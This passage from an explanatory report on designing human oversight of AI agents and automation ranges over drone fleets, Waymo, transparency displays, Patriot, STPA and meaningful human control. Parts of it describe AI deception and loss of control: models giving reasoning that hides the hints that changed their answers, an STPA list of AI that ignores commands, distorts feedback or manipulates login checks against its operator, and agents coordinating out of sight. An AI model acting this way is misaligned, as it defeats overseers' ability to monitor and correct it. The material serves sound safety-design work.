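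The unpredictability that makes a foundation model hard to supervise also makes it hard to team up with. Teaming requires a shared understanding of the machine's limits, which people can't have if nobody knows those limits. Tsamados and colleagues concede that this requirement is probably the hardest to meet. They also admit that the evidence on teaming is thin. A review of 76 experiments on human-machine teams by Thomas O'Neill and colleagues found that researchers had mostly used laboratory simulations and games. Tsamados and colleagues have thus made a stronger case against supervision alone than for replacing it with teaming. They accept that some uses may be too risky for unpredictable AI under any form of human control.

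Other researchers object to the word "teammate". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2021 that it overstates what designers can deliver and may mislead users. Shneiderman prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves a person's goals and the person remains in control. The National Academies, however, find the metaphor useful because it directs designers' attention to coordination and mutual support. They note that military teams have long included animals, and that calling something a team member doesn't make it equal in authority or responsibility. They accept, though, that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being good teammates.

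Much of this disagreement disappears once one separates how closely people and machines work together from who decides when they disagree. The National Academies report that researchers who study teaming generally agree that a human should be in charge. In the office game, the more autonomous agents could question a participant's command once but then had to obey it unless the participant changed their mind, so the two could collaborate while the participant kept the final say. Shneiderman's worry still applies to what operators expect, because someone who thinks of the agent as a colleague may assume that it will speak up when it is confused.

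Joint control also makes responsibility harder to assign. Like Flemisch and colleagues, Tsamados and colleagues want an operator's responsibility to match their abilities, which leaves open who takes on the remaining responsibility. A drone company still has to decide this before an accident, even if it describes its agent as a teammate.

### Designing for several workable divisions

*Cognitive work analysis*, a method developed by Jens Rasmussen and colleagues, starts with the work and addresses who does it late in the analysis. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* proposes using this method for AI. It has five parts, shown here for the drone fleet.

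| Part of the analysis | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Work domain | What is the system for, and what limits and resources does it have? | Deliver parcels safely, with eight landing sites and limited battery power |
| Activity | What needs doing in situations that recur? | Find a safe site when the wind rises |
| Strategies | In what ways could it be done? | Search a map, use the camera or phone the customer |
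| Social organisation and cooperation | Who could do it? | The operator, the agent, a depot worker or several of them together |
| Competencies | What must each of them be able to do? | Read the battery state, recognise a crowd |

The fourth question is who *could* do the work, while Fitts' list is for deciding who *should*. Several arrangements are usually possible, and the designer tries to support as many of them as is practical.

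Suppose the fleet has five tasks, each of which either the operator or the agent could do. There are $2^5 = 32$ ways to divide them, or 16 if the operator can manage at most two tasks at once. If the agent then loses its weather data and can no longer plan routes, the operator has to. Five of the 16 divisions still work, because the operator can plan routes and do at most one of the other four tasks. A company that had built only a division in which the agent plans routes would have no working division left.

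*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* illustrates the idea with a hypothetical ambulance service. The software sends the nearest ambulance to a patient with a broken leg and a more distant one, whose crew can perform resuscitation, to a patient having a heart attack. A dispatcher notices that the first ambulance is closer to the heart attack patient and sends it there too, so that its crew can do what they can until the other arrives. In another case, a driver meets a blocked road and cuts across a golf course, and the software works out a new route from there. The designers did not decide beforehand who would solve either problem.

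Field studies lend some support to this approach. On US Navy aircraft carriers, researchers saw crews drop the formal hierarchy when work became demanding and reorganise themselves without orders. Designers have used parts of cognitive work analysis to plan crews for military aircraft. But the 2023 paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that the method works for AI systems that reorganise themselves, and that analysing a whole organisation takes a lot of effort.

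The approach also has the same trade-off as adaptive automation. With 16 possible ways to divide the work, people need to know which one is in use. Carrier crews have long practice at working this out from each other's behaviour. An operator would need other cues from an AI agent, and providing them is a central concern of coactive design.

### Removing the driver

A company can avoid many of these difficulties by removing the operator from the task. Waymo's robotaxis, which run in 15 US cities, have no driver in the car who could lose awareness or take over too late.

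Waymo's own analysis found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo says the 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had about 58. The analysis counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

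TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) lists reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so past crash data may not reflect how its current cars perform.

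Waymo's driverless cars have done less well on freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its other markets. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

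Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions, corrective changes and a pause, and Waymo began gradually bringing back freeway rides in late July. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall over cars that had driven past ramp closure signs. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that California's regulator still found "recurring incursions" into construction zones.

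The freeway incidents are consistent with the crash figures, because a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count, however close it came to the workers. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page also compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets, and the company began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025. The record is strong evidence that the cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers in the conditions where they have mostly driven, but much weaker evidence about their safety in freeway construction zones.

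Removing the driver also removed a person whom other people could direct. When a police officer signals a driver to stop, the driver will usually stop and wait. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo issued two recalls in November, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) states that the cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals and that the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. In 2014, Cummings had cited a traffic officer's gestures as something that seems simple but is extremely hard for a driverless car.

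People still control driverless cars, but less directly. Remote staff can help a car that runs into trouble, engineers can change the software in every car, and the state can close the freeways to all of them. Each has less influence than a driver would over what a car does in the next few seconds. The state's ban worked, but it also stopped freeway trips that would have gone well. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

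## Designing AI behaviour that operators can see, anticipate and direct

A company that keeps a human operator still has to design an AI that a person can work with. Even if the company divides the tasks sensibly, what the operator does affects what the AI can do next, and vice versa.

### What people need from a machine partner

In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues described what people rely on when they do a job together, and asked what a machine would need to take part. Partners agree to work together and to warn each other before they drop out. They maintain *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions they share. They can redirect one another when priorities change. Above all, they need *mutual predictability*, because people can plan their own actions only if they know roughly what their partners will do.

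People who work together for a long time become predictable to one another, and organisations with high staff turnover use fixed procedures instead. People also signal when they are about to become less predictable. A driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights, and an AI agent could give a similar warning when it departs from its usual plan. Klein and colleagues added that operators may hesitate to adapt their own work to an agent that keeps adapting to them.

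They also wanted machines to show when they are near their limits, since automatic correction can hide a growing problem such as ice on a wing. An alarm with a fixed threshold only partly solves this, because it tends to go off too early or too late.

A machine can be hard to work with even if it never makes a mistake. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) had 24 students collect coloured blocks from nine rooms in a computer game and deliver them in a set order. Each student had a software partner that did its tasks perfectly but reported only when it finished one, and neither could see the other. The partner had four levels of autonomy, ranging from one where the student directed its every movement to one where the student gave a single command and it did the rest.

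With each increase in autonomy, students found the partner less demanding but felt less aware of what it was doing and would do next. At the highest level, the student and partner most often wasted time carrying blocks of the same colour, and the partner most often blocked the student's way into a room. Students lost ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them at this level.

Autonomy's effect on overall speed is less clear. Average completion times were worse at the highest level than at the one below it, but the differences between levels were not statistically significant. The paper reports that 83% of students were not at their fastest with the most autonomous partner, but with four levels, about 75% would be expected if autonomy made no difference. The researchers deliberately left out messages about the partner's plans, so the errors reflect neglected coordination and are not an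 inevitable result of autonomy.

### Coactive design, step by step

Johnson and colleagues developed coactive design to prevent such failures. Designers using the method start from the tasks and work out what the people and machines involved need to see, predict and change.

The designer first breaks the work into small tasks and notes the knowledge and abilities each requires. The designer then lists the possible arrangements, such as the agent doing a task with the operator's help or the reverse, and rates both parties on four-colour scales.

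| Colour | Party doing the task | Party supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not fully reliably | Could make the work more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the ability needed, but not enough | Must help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

The ratings show where one party depends on the other. Orange in the last column marks a dependency that the design must support. Yellow and green mark optional dependencies, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues have the impression that handling optional dependencies well distinguishes great teams from good ones.

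Finally, the designer derives requirements from each dependency. This table covers drone routing when the agent does the work and the operator supports it.

| Task | Agent | Operator | Operator must see | Operator must foresee | Operator must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate a path around mapped obstacles | Green | Red | – | – | – |
| Judge whether a park is free of people | Yellow | Yellow | The camera image | That the agent will ask when unsure | Whether the drone may cross |
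| Find out about local events | Orange | Orange | Which events the agent knows about | How soon routes will change after a new entry | Which streets are closed, and when |
| Choose the order of stops | Green | Green | The planned order | When the order becomes final | The position of any stop |

In the third row, the agent can read published notices but can't take a phone call from the police about a parade, so it depends on the operator for that information. The operator needs to see whether the agent already knows about the parade, know how quickly the drones will respond, and have a way to close the street. In the first row, the operator has nothing to contribute, so displaying the calculation would only distract them. The company should focus on making that software reliable.

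A full table would also cover the reverse case, in which the operator draws a route and the agent warns that the battery won't last. A person and a computer can also depend on each other within one task. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) lists what a computer choosing an action may need from a person, including preferences, limits and approval, and what the person needs from the computer.

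The designer then picks a mechanism for each requirement. For the park, the company could copy a design by the roboticist Terrence Fong. When his robot was unsure about an obstacle, it sent its operator a picture and asked whether it could drive through. If the operator took too long to answer, the robot decided for itself. The designer must also check that a new mechanism hasn't broken something else.

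Johnson and colleagues prepared for a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. They recorded a sequence of movements for picking up a hose and had the robot replay it. The robot couldn't tell whether it had grasped the hose, and automating the sequence had removed the operator's chance to check. The team changed the software to show each movement before it happened and let the operator alter, repeat or skip it. In the contest, operators ran 50 such sequences on the hose task and stepped in during half of them. Eight sequences failed, and the operators recovered each time.

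The team came first with 52 of 60 points, ahead of a runner-up with 39. One win by the method's inventors is weak evidence for the method, because the team may have had better engineers. How the operators used their controls is more informative. They positioned the robot's arms with a preview tool 99% of the time and adjusted individual joints for the other 1%. Without those joint adjustments, they would have failed three of the five hose runs. A company could therefore be making a serious mistake if it removes a drone control because operators rarely use it.

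### Transparency displays

*Transparency displays* show the operator the basis for a machine's actions or advice. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a widely used three-level scheme. Designers can add the machine's confidence to any level.

| What the display shows | Example for drone 3 |
|---|---|
| Level 1: what the machine is doing | Diverting to the park |
| Level 2: why | The wind over the river is too strong |
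| Level 3: what it expects next | Landing at 14:05 with 22% battery |
| Confidence | 90% sure that the park is clear |

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, students saw little more than how the adviser weighed speed, fuel and the risk of discovery. In the other half, they also saw its calculations and predicted results.

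The fuller display led students to accept more of the correct advice. They also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the adviser more. But they did not reject more of the wrong advice, even though the display contained the evidence they needed. For example, if the adviser had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its calculation.

Operators' overall accuracy can improve without them catching any more of the AI's errors. Suppose 75 of 100 recommendations are correct, and an operator accepts 60 of the correct ones and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones. With a better display, the operator accepts 66 of the correct ones but still rejects only 15 of the wrong ones. The operator now decides correctly 81 times instead of 75, but still accepts ten wrong recommendations.

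Stating the adviser's confidence brought no overall benefit. Students saw it described as either "highly" confident, meaning it was right 90% of the time, or "somewhat" confident, meaning 60%. They rejected more of the "somewhat" confident advice, whether it was right or wrong. An operator who rejects ten pieces of that advice at random avoids four errors on average but loses six correct answers. Such labels help more when low confidence means that the advice is usually wrong. In an earlier study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, low-confidence advice about ice on aircraft was right only 25% of the time, and pilots who saw the adviser's confidence were less prone to automation bias.

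Transparency doesn't help all experienced operators. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 US Army aviators handle four computer tasks at once, with automation available to take over some of them. Displays that explained the automation's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload and reduced their understanding of the situation. Aviators understood more when they chose whether to hand over a task than when the system forced the change. The best combination was a plain display with voluntary handovers.

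Results from ships are more favourable. For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system that steers ships away from collisions. Koen van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected awareness and performance in this setting but not workload.

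The number of competing tasks may explain much of the difference. The students and navigators mainly had to interpret one system, so extra detail about it helped them do their job. The aviators had three other tasks to do while they read. Drone operators also have competing tasks for most of the day, but when a single drone needs approval, they mainly have to interpret one system, as the students did.

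### Showing the limits of the process

A display can help an operator judge an AI's action without explaining the AI. In *ecological interface design*, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed around 1990, the display shows what the physical process allows. Vicente and colleagues found in experiments that such displays helped people diagnose faults in a simulated system of pumps and heated water tanks.

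One important limit on a drone is how far it can still fly. Let $v$ be its speed through the air, $w$ the speed of a steady wind and $t$ the flying time left in the battery. If the drone flies faster than the wind, it can reach any point inside a circle of radius $vt$ centred a distance $wt$ downwind of its current position. At 15 metres per second, with a wind of 5 metres per second and six minutes of power, the circle has a radius of 5.4 kilometres and is centred 1.8 kilometres downwind. The drone can therefore fly 7.2 kilometres with the wind but only 3.6 kilometres against it.

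The display could draw this circle on the map, alongside the landing sites and no-fly areas. If the agent proposes a site 4 kilometres upwind, the operator can see at once that the plan will fail, whether the cause is old weather data or a flaw in the routing model. The operator can also see which other sites are within reach.

The circle is only as accurate as its data. If the display takes its flying time from the same faulty battery estimate as the agent, the circle will make a bad plan look safe, so the company should draw it from a separate measurement. The approach also works best where engineers know the laws that govern the process. A display can show a programmer which files a coding agent is allowed to change, but nobody can draw a similar boundary between correct and incorrect code.

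### Motion that people can read

How a drone flies can also show operators what it is about to do. In 2013 Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa distinguished *predictable* motion, which is what an observer expects from a robot whose goal they already know, from *legible* motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly. Designers often confuse the two, but the researchers' experiments showed that they can conflict.

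Suppose a drone is heading for one of two landing sites a kilometre ahead and 200 metres apart. An observer at first considers the sites equally likely, and halves the odds of a site for every 20 metres by which the drone's route there would exceed the shortest one. If the drone flies straight to the left-hand site, it is only 50 metres left of centre at the halfway point. Going to the other site from there would add just 20 metres to the shortest route, so the observer is about 66% sure of the left-hand one. If the drone instead swings out to 150 metres left of centre by halfway, the observer is about 88% sure at that point, and the whole flight is only 20 metres longer.

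The wider path helps a pedestrian near the landing sites who doesn't know the plan, but an operator who knows it may mistake the curve for a fault. Where the operator has a screen, showing the planned path avoids this conflict, much as the preview of the robot's movements did in the DARPA contest.

### Explanations that persuade

Many AI systems explain individual recommendations, for example by highlighting the part of an image that most influenced the result. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 articles on what people want from such explanations. Developers needed information about how a model works internally, while end users needed information about its results and behaviour. Telling users about a system's limits and likely failures could increase their trust and acceptance.

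However, greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice people accept is correct. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), where people judged reviews and answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the combined results of person and AI. In the research on uncrewed vehicles, a 2021 study by Adella Bhaskara and colleagues likewise found that more transparency made people less likely to reject wrong advice.

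An explanation can still help people use an imperfect adviser. In an experiment on avoiding ship collisions, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told participants beforehand which features of the situation the adviser took into account. Participants then followed its advice more and performed better. The greater acceptance presumably helped because people had been rejecting too much good advice. Before adding explanations, a company therefore needs to know whether its operators more often reject good advice or accept bad advice, and it should measure their responses to each separately.

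### When a language model explains itself

The students' display in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment showed the adviser's actual calculation, so a missing rain symbol revealed an error. A language model explains its own action by generating more text, and the reasons in that text may not be the ones that produced the action.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, even when it was wrong. They wrote plausible arguments for these answers and almost never mentioned the pattern. Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Both studies used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so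 the rates may have changed.

A model's account can still be useful evidence, as it was for the monitors that caught most of the Anthropic incidents they were tested on. But operators should check such accounts. If the agent reports that it sent drone 4 east because of the wind, an engineer can rerun the decision with calm weather. If the drone still goes east, the wind was not decisive.

An operator rarely has time for such a test during a flight. Statements about what will happen are easier to check than statements about reasons. An operator can check "Drone 4 will land in the park by 14:05" within minutes, and after seeing a few hundred such forecasts can learn how far to rely on them. Separate software could also record which weather data the agent read, so that the operator doesn't depend on the agent's account.

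### Letting people set an AI partner's behaviour

People could tell an AI partner how to behave instead of asking what it intends. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) studied this in *Controllable Complementarity*, using a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* in which two cooks put onions in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it. The team scores one point per dish.

During training, the AI also received a bonus or penalty for its own actions. Its total reward was

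$$r' = r + \omega_1 b_1 + \omega_2 b_2 + \omega_3 b_3,$$

where $r$ is the team's reward, and each $b$ is 1 when the AI delivers a dish, adds an onion or plates a soup, and 0 otherwise. The researchers drew new random weights $\omega$ for each game and gave them to the AI as input, so it learned to behave differently under different weights. A person could later set the weights to "discourage" ($-1$), "neutral" (0) or "encourage" (1).

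In the first experiment, 59 people played with this AI and with one that had trained only with copies of itself. Teams with the new AI delivered more dishes in four of the five kitchens. The researchers attribute this to the new AI's varied training, which had prepared it for different kinds of partner. Players' control over the AI doesn't explain the result, because the researchers had hidden the settings and fixed them at neutral.

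The second experiment tested the effect of control. In each of two kitchens, 116 people played three rounds with each of three partners. They could set the first partner's behaviour. The second had random settings that they could see but not change, and the third had random settings that they couldn't see. After each round they rated the partner on a 21-point scale. The table shows how ratings of the first two partners differed from ratings of the third, after adjusting for the team's score.

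| Rating | Settings visible but fixed | Participant chose the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | +1.76 | +2.09 |
| Effective | +0.39 (not significant) | +1.55 |
| Enjoyable | +0.18 (not significant) | +1.39 |

Seeing the settings made the partner feel more predictable, and choosing them added little predictability. Choosing them did make the partner seem more effective and enjoyable. When participants picked a partner for the final round, they were most likely to pick the one they could control. They were less pleased with a partner whose behaviour didn't seem to match its settings, especially when they had chosen those settings themselves.

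McDonald and Gonzalez compared ratings at equal scores and did not test whether control raised the scores. Participants' choices suggest that control may not always do so. In three of the five kitchens, they tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. The researchers think participants gave up some performance for a more predictable partner. Participants may also not have known which settings worked best, since they had only three rounds in each kitchen to try nine combinations.

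### Whether felt control is real control

In the cooking game, people rated a partner as more effective when they had chosen its settings, even after the analysis allowed for the number of dishes. Part of this improvement could be real, since a partner that does the jobs someone dislikes is easier to work with. But the rating isn't a reliable measure of how much the person influenced the result.

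Conversely, the developers who tested a dashboard for supervising several coding agents finished more tasks with it but did not feel significantly more in control. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found that how much 17 military aviators said they trusted automation did not predict how much they used it. Those who used it more scored better but did not feel they had less work.

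Such gaps matter when a company decides how much work to give an operator. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators believed, on average, that they could manage 7.54 drones with software that suggested what to do next and 6.83 without it. A company that added a seventh drone because of that belief would still need to find out whether its operators could manage it.

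The company could measure actual control by comparing what happens with and without a command. Suppose an operator sets the fleet to avoid the town centre, and 95% of flights do so. If 94% would have avoided it anyway, the setting changed only one flight in a hundred. An operator who sees only the 95% will probably feel more in control than they are. The company could run the same day's orders through a simulator with the setting on and off, then repeat the test with commands that conflict with the agent's usual plan.

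### The cost of every display and setting

Klein and colleagues warned that coordination takes time and energy. For the same reason, Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide enough observability, predictability and directability for the dependencies they have chosen to support, rather than as much as possible.

If the agent revises each of six drones' plans every 30 seconds, and each explanation takes eight seconds to read, the operator has 48 seconds of reading every half minute and falls behind even without doing anything else. If the display explains only departures from an agreed plan, and each drone has one every ten minutes, reading takes up 8% of the operator's time. This reduction depends on the software identifying which departures matter. Vogl and colleagues similarly recommend offering explanations on demand or only in certain phases of a flight. Explaining the system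 beforehand, as Pharmer and colleagues did, takes no attention during the task, while a pause before approval deliberately takes some.

Settings can also cause the mode confusion that troubled airline pilots. Two settings with three values each give one drone nine possible behaviours. If the operator can set all six drones separately, the fleet has $9^6 = 531{,}441$ combinations. An operator who on Monday told drone 4 to avoid main roads, and forgot to change it back, may be confused by its route on Tuesday. Applying the same settings to every drone would cut the combinations to nine, but the operator could no longer make an exception for one drone.

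## Training, hazard analysis and rules for oversight

A good display is little help to an operator who is too tired to read it or has forgotten how to fly. Employers are mostly responsible for preventing this, though some governments now regulate it too.

### Remedies for tired overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents wears people down. They collected remedies from earlier research and added a few of their own. They tested none of these remedies in the paper, but other researchers have tested some in other settings.

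| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction, such as deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Anchoring and automation bias | Reduced over-reliance in an experiment |
| Aids for regaining awareness, such as reviewing related changes together | Being out of the loop, too much information | A dashboard helped developers finish tasks but did not make them feel more in control |
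| Breaks and rotation | Fading attention | Rest helped in laboratory watch-keeping |
| Training to notice one's own fatigue | Approval fatigue | No test with AI agents cited |
| Regular practice without AI | Loss of skill | Automation that hands tasks back from time to time helped people retain skills |

Friction makes the user do some thinking before an action goes ahead. In an earlier example, the operator adopted the fault-diagnosis model's answer 40% of the time, and both were wrong on 2.3% of flights. If recording their own judgement first cut that 40% to 10%, both would be wrong on

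$$0.05 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.10) = 0.95\%$$

of flights. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three kinds of friction with 199 people, including a version in which people decided before they saw the AI's recommendation. Friction reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A company that chooses software by user satisfaction may therefore remove the friction that works.

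Rotation is expensive because every change of operator requires a handover. If each newcomer needs 15 minutes to catch up before a 30-minute watch, the company pays for 45 minutes of work per watch. Longer watches cost less but leave more time for attention to fade. Rotating people between AI-assisted and unassisted work also gives them practice. This probably matters most for those still learning, since the evidence that veterans lose skill is weaker.

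Training people to notice their own fatigue seems to be the weakest remedy, because people judge their own awareness badly. Breaks at fixed times don't depend on that judgement, and neither does separating roles so that the person who approves an agent's work doesn't also benefit from finishing it quickly.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors, called *canaries*, to measure how many the overseer catches. Ten real errors in 10,000 drone flights are too few to give a good estimate of an operator's catch rate. If the operator catches 50 of 100 planted errors, the company can be fairly confident that the operator catches between 40% and 60% of errors like those. Planting also makes errors more common, which should help the operator look for them, so the catch rate may drop again when the planting stops. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace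 surveillance. If catch rates affect pay, operators have a reason to get good at spotting planted errors specifically.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, the Army psychologist John Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, where it was much easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to trust it after using it against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Hawley warned against trusting it in a 1992 paper.

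In the first incident, Patriot classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew's rules allowed them to engage it in self-defence. The two airmen on board died. Commanders then left the automatic mode on but had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything fired.

Soon afterwards, radar interference caused a nonexistent ballistic missile to appear on the system's displays. The battalion's tactical director ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, its missile struck a US Navy F-18. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White.

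The tactical director either didn't know what mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army inquiry recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. The inquiry also criticised that training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, since the crew has no good basis for overruling it.

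Operators may not learn about failures from ordinary experience either. If a drone agent fails on 0.1% of flights and each trainee supervises 500 flights, about 61% of trainees ($0.999^{500}$) would qualify without seeing a failure. The company therefore has to stage failures, including some in which the display looks normal.

The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question how Patriot classified a target. But it didn't make the training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reports that similar incidents kept happening in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Crews therefore need practice at working out what the system is doing when they face unfamiliar problems, as well as rehearsal of known failures.

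Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training would look like, and suspects that people may be unable to supervise such a system reliably. He had predicted trouble years earlier, so he may be inclined to see the incidents as proof that he was right, but the inquiry's criticism of the drills supports him. He does not oppose automation in general. In a mass missile attack, a crew that checked every shot could be overwhelmed.

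### Analysing a control loop with STPA

Better training might have helped the tactical director, but so might a system in which readying a launcher could not fire it. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) to find such flaws before they cause accidents. Older methods mainly look for parts that might break, whereas STPA treats an accident as a failure to keep the whole system within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works as intended.

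An analyst starts by naming the losses to prevent and the *hazards*, the system states that could lead to them. For the drone fleet, the loss might be an injury to someone on the ground, and the hazard might be a drone flying low over a crowd.

The analyst then draws the control structure. In one of the fleet's control loops, the operator closes an area, the coordinating agent receives the command and reroutes the drones, and a map shows the operator where the drones are and which areas are closed.

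The next step is to list *unsafe control actions*. A command can be unsafe in four ways, shown here using the command to close a school field on sports day.

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The operator doesn't give it when it is necessary | The operator never closes the field |
| The operator gives it when it creates a hazard | Closing the field removes the only landing site that drone 3 can reach |
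| The operator gives it at the wrong time | A drone is already descending, and turns back over the crowd |
| It lasts for the wrong time | The closure ends before sports day does |

The last step is to find out how each could happen. Suppose the operator closes the field at 14:00 for an event that ends at 15:30. The software ends every closure after an hour so that forgotten ones don't accumulate, but the operator believes closures last until someone cancels them. At 15:00 the agent starts sending drones over the field again. The timer, the agent and the map have all worked correctly, so an engineer looking for broken parts would find none.

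For each cause, the analyst writes a *safety constraint*, a rule that the design must enforce.

| Part of the loop | Possible cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's mental model | The operator doesn't know that closures expire | The operator must set an end time for every closure |
| Feedback | The map doesn't show when a closure will end | The display must warn the operator ten minutes before |
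| Command | The operator's extension arrives late | The closure must continue until the operator confirms that it can end |
| Agent and drones | The agent applies closures only to new flights | Drones already inside must leave by a safe route |

New constraints can create new hazards. If a busy operator never confirms that closures can end, the closures will accumulate until a drone with a weak battery has nowhere to land. The analyst therefore has to repeat the analysis with the constraints in place.

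*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adds a list of AI-related causes for each part of such a loop. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) The people in charge may be too slow to keep up with the AI, or unwilling to switch it off because their organisation depends on it. They may relax a safety rule after a period without incidents that was only good luck. They may also overestimate or underestimate the AI, or rely on a mental model that an update has made outdated.

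Other entries concern an AI that works against its controller. It might ignore a command that conflicts with its own goals, distort the information it sends back, or manipulate the login check so it can treat the real operator as an impostor. An engineer used to analysing valves and pumps would have no reason to consider these possibilities. An AI might also refuse a command because it recognises that obeying would be dangerous, so requiring it to always obey isn't automatically safe.

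Barrett and colleagues tried the list on an invented case, an intelligence agency's AI that scans chats for bomb threats, and found that many entries applied. They didn't compare the list with another method, so the exercise doesn't show that the list finds more hazards. The list covers only a human controlling one system in use and leaves out interactions between AI agents, so it would have been little help in foreseeing the message board that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents used to coordinate.

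### Meaningful human control

Analysts can use STPA to find how control might fail, but not to determine who should have control or why. The concept of meaningful human control is meant to answer those questions. According to Liu and Xu, the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later turned the concept into two conditions. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) applies these conditions to AI more widely.

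The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to the way mercury in a thermometer follows the temperature and not the humidity. The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to properly understand what it can do, what effects it may have and what is morally at stake.

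If an operator closes a school field to protect the children there, a drone agent that tracks only the command will avoid the field, but it will fly over the park next door if the children move there. An agent that tracked the reason for the command would avoid the park too, but it would be harder to predict, because the operator would have to foresee which cases it would treat as similar.

The Patriot system met neither condition in the F-18 incident. Its automatic mode responded to a radar track without accounting for whether a friendly aircraft was in the way, and the person who gave the order was not thinking about which mode the batteries were in.

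Meaningful human control also differs from an operator's ability to intervene. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes it as control that people can have without operating the system. A drone fleet could satisfy both conditions through its designers, even if the operator on duty couldn't stop any of the drones. To guard against this, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system, much as Flemisch and colleagues recommend.

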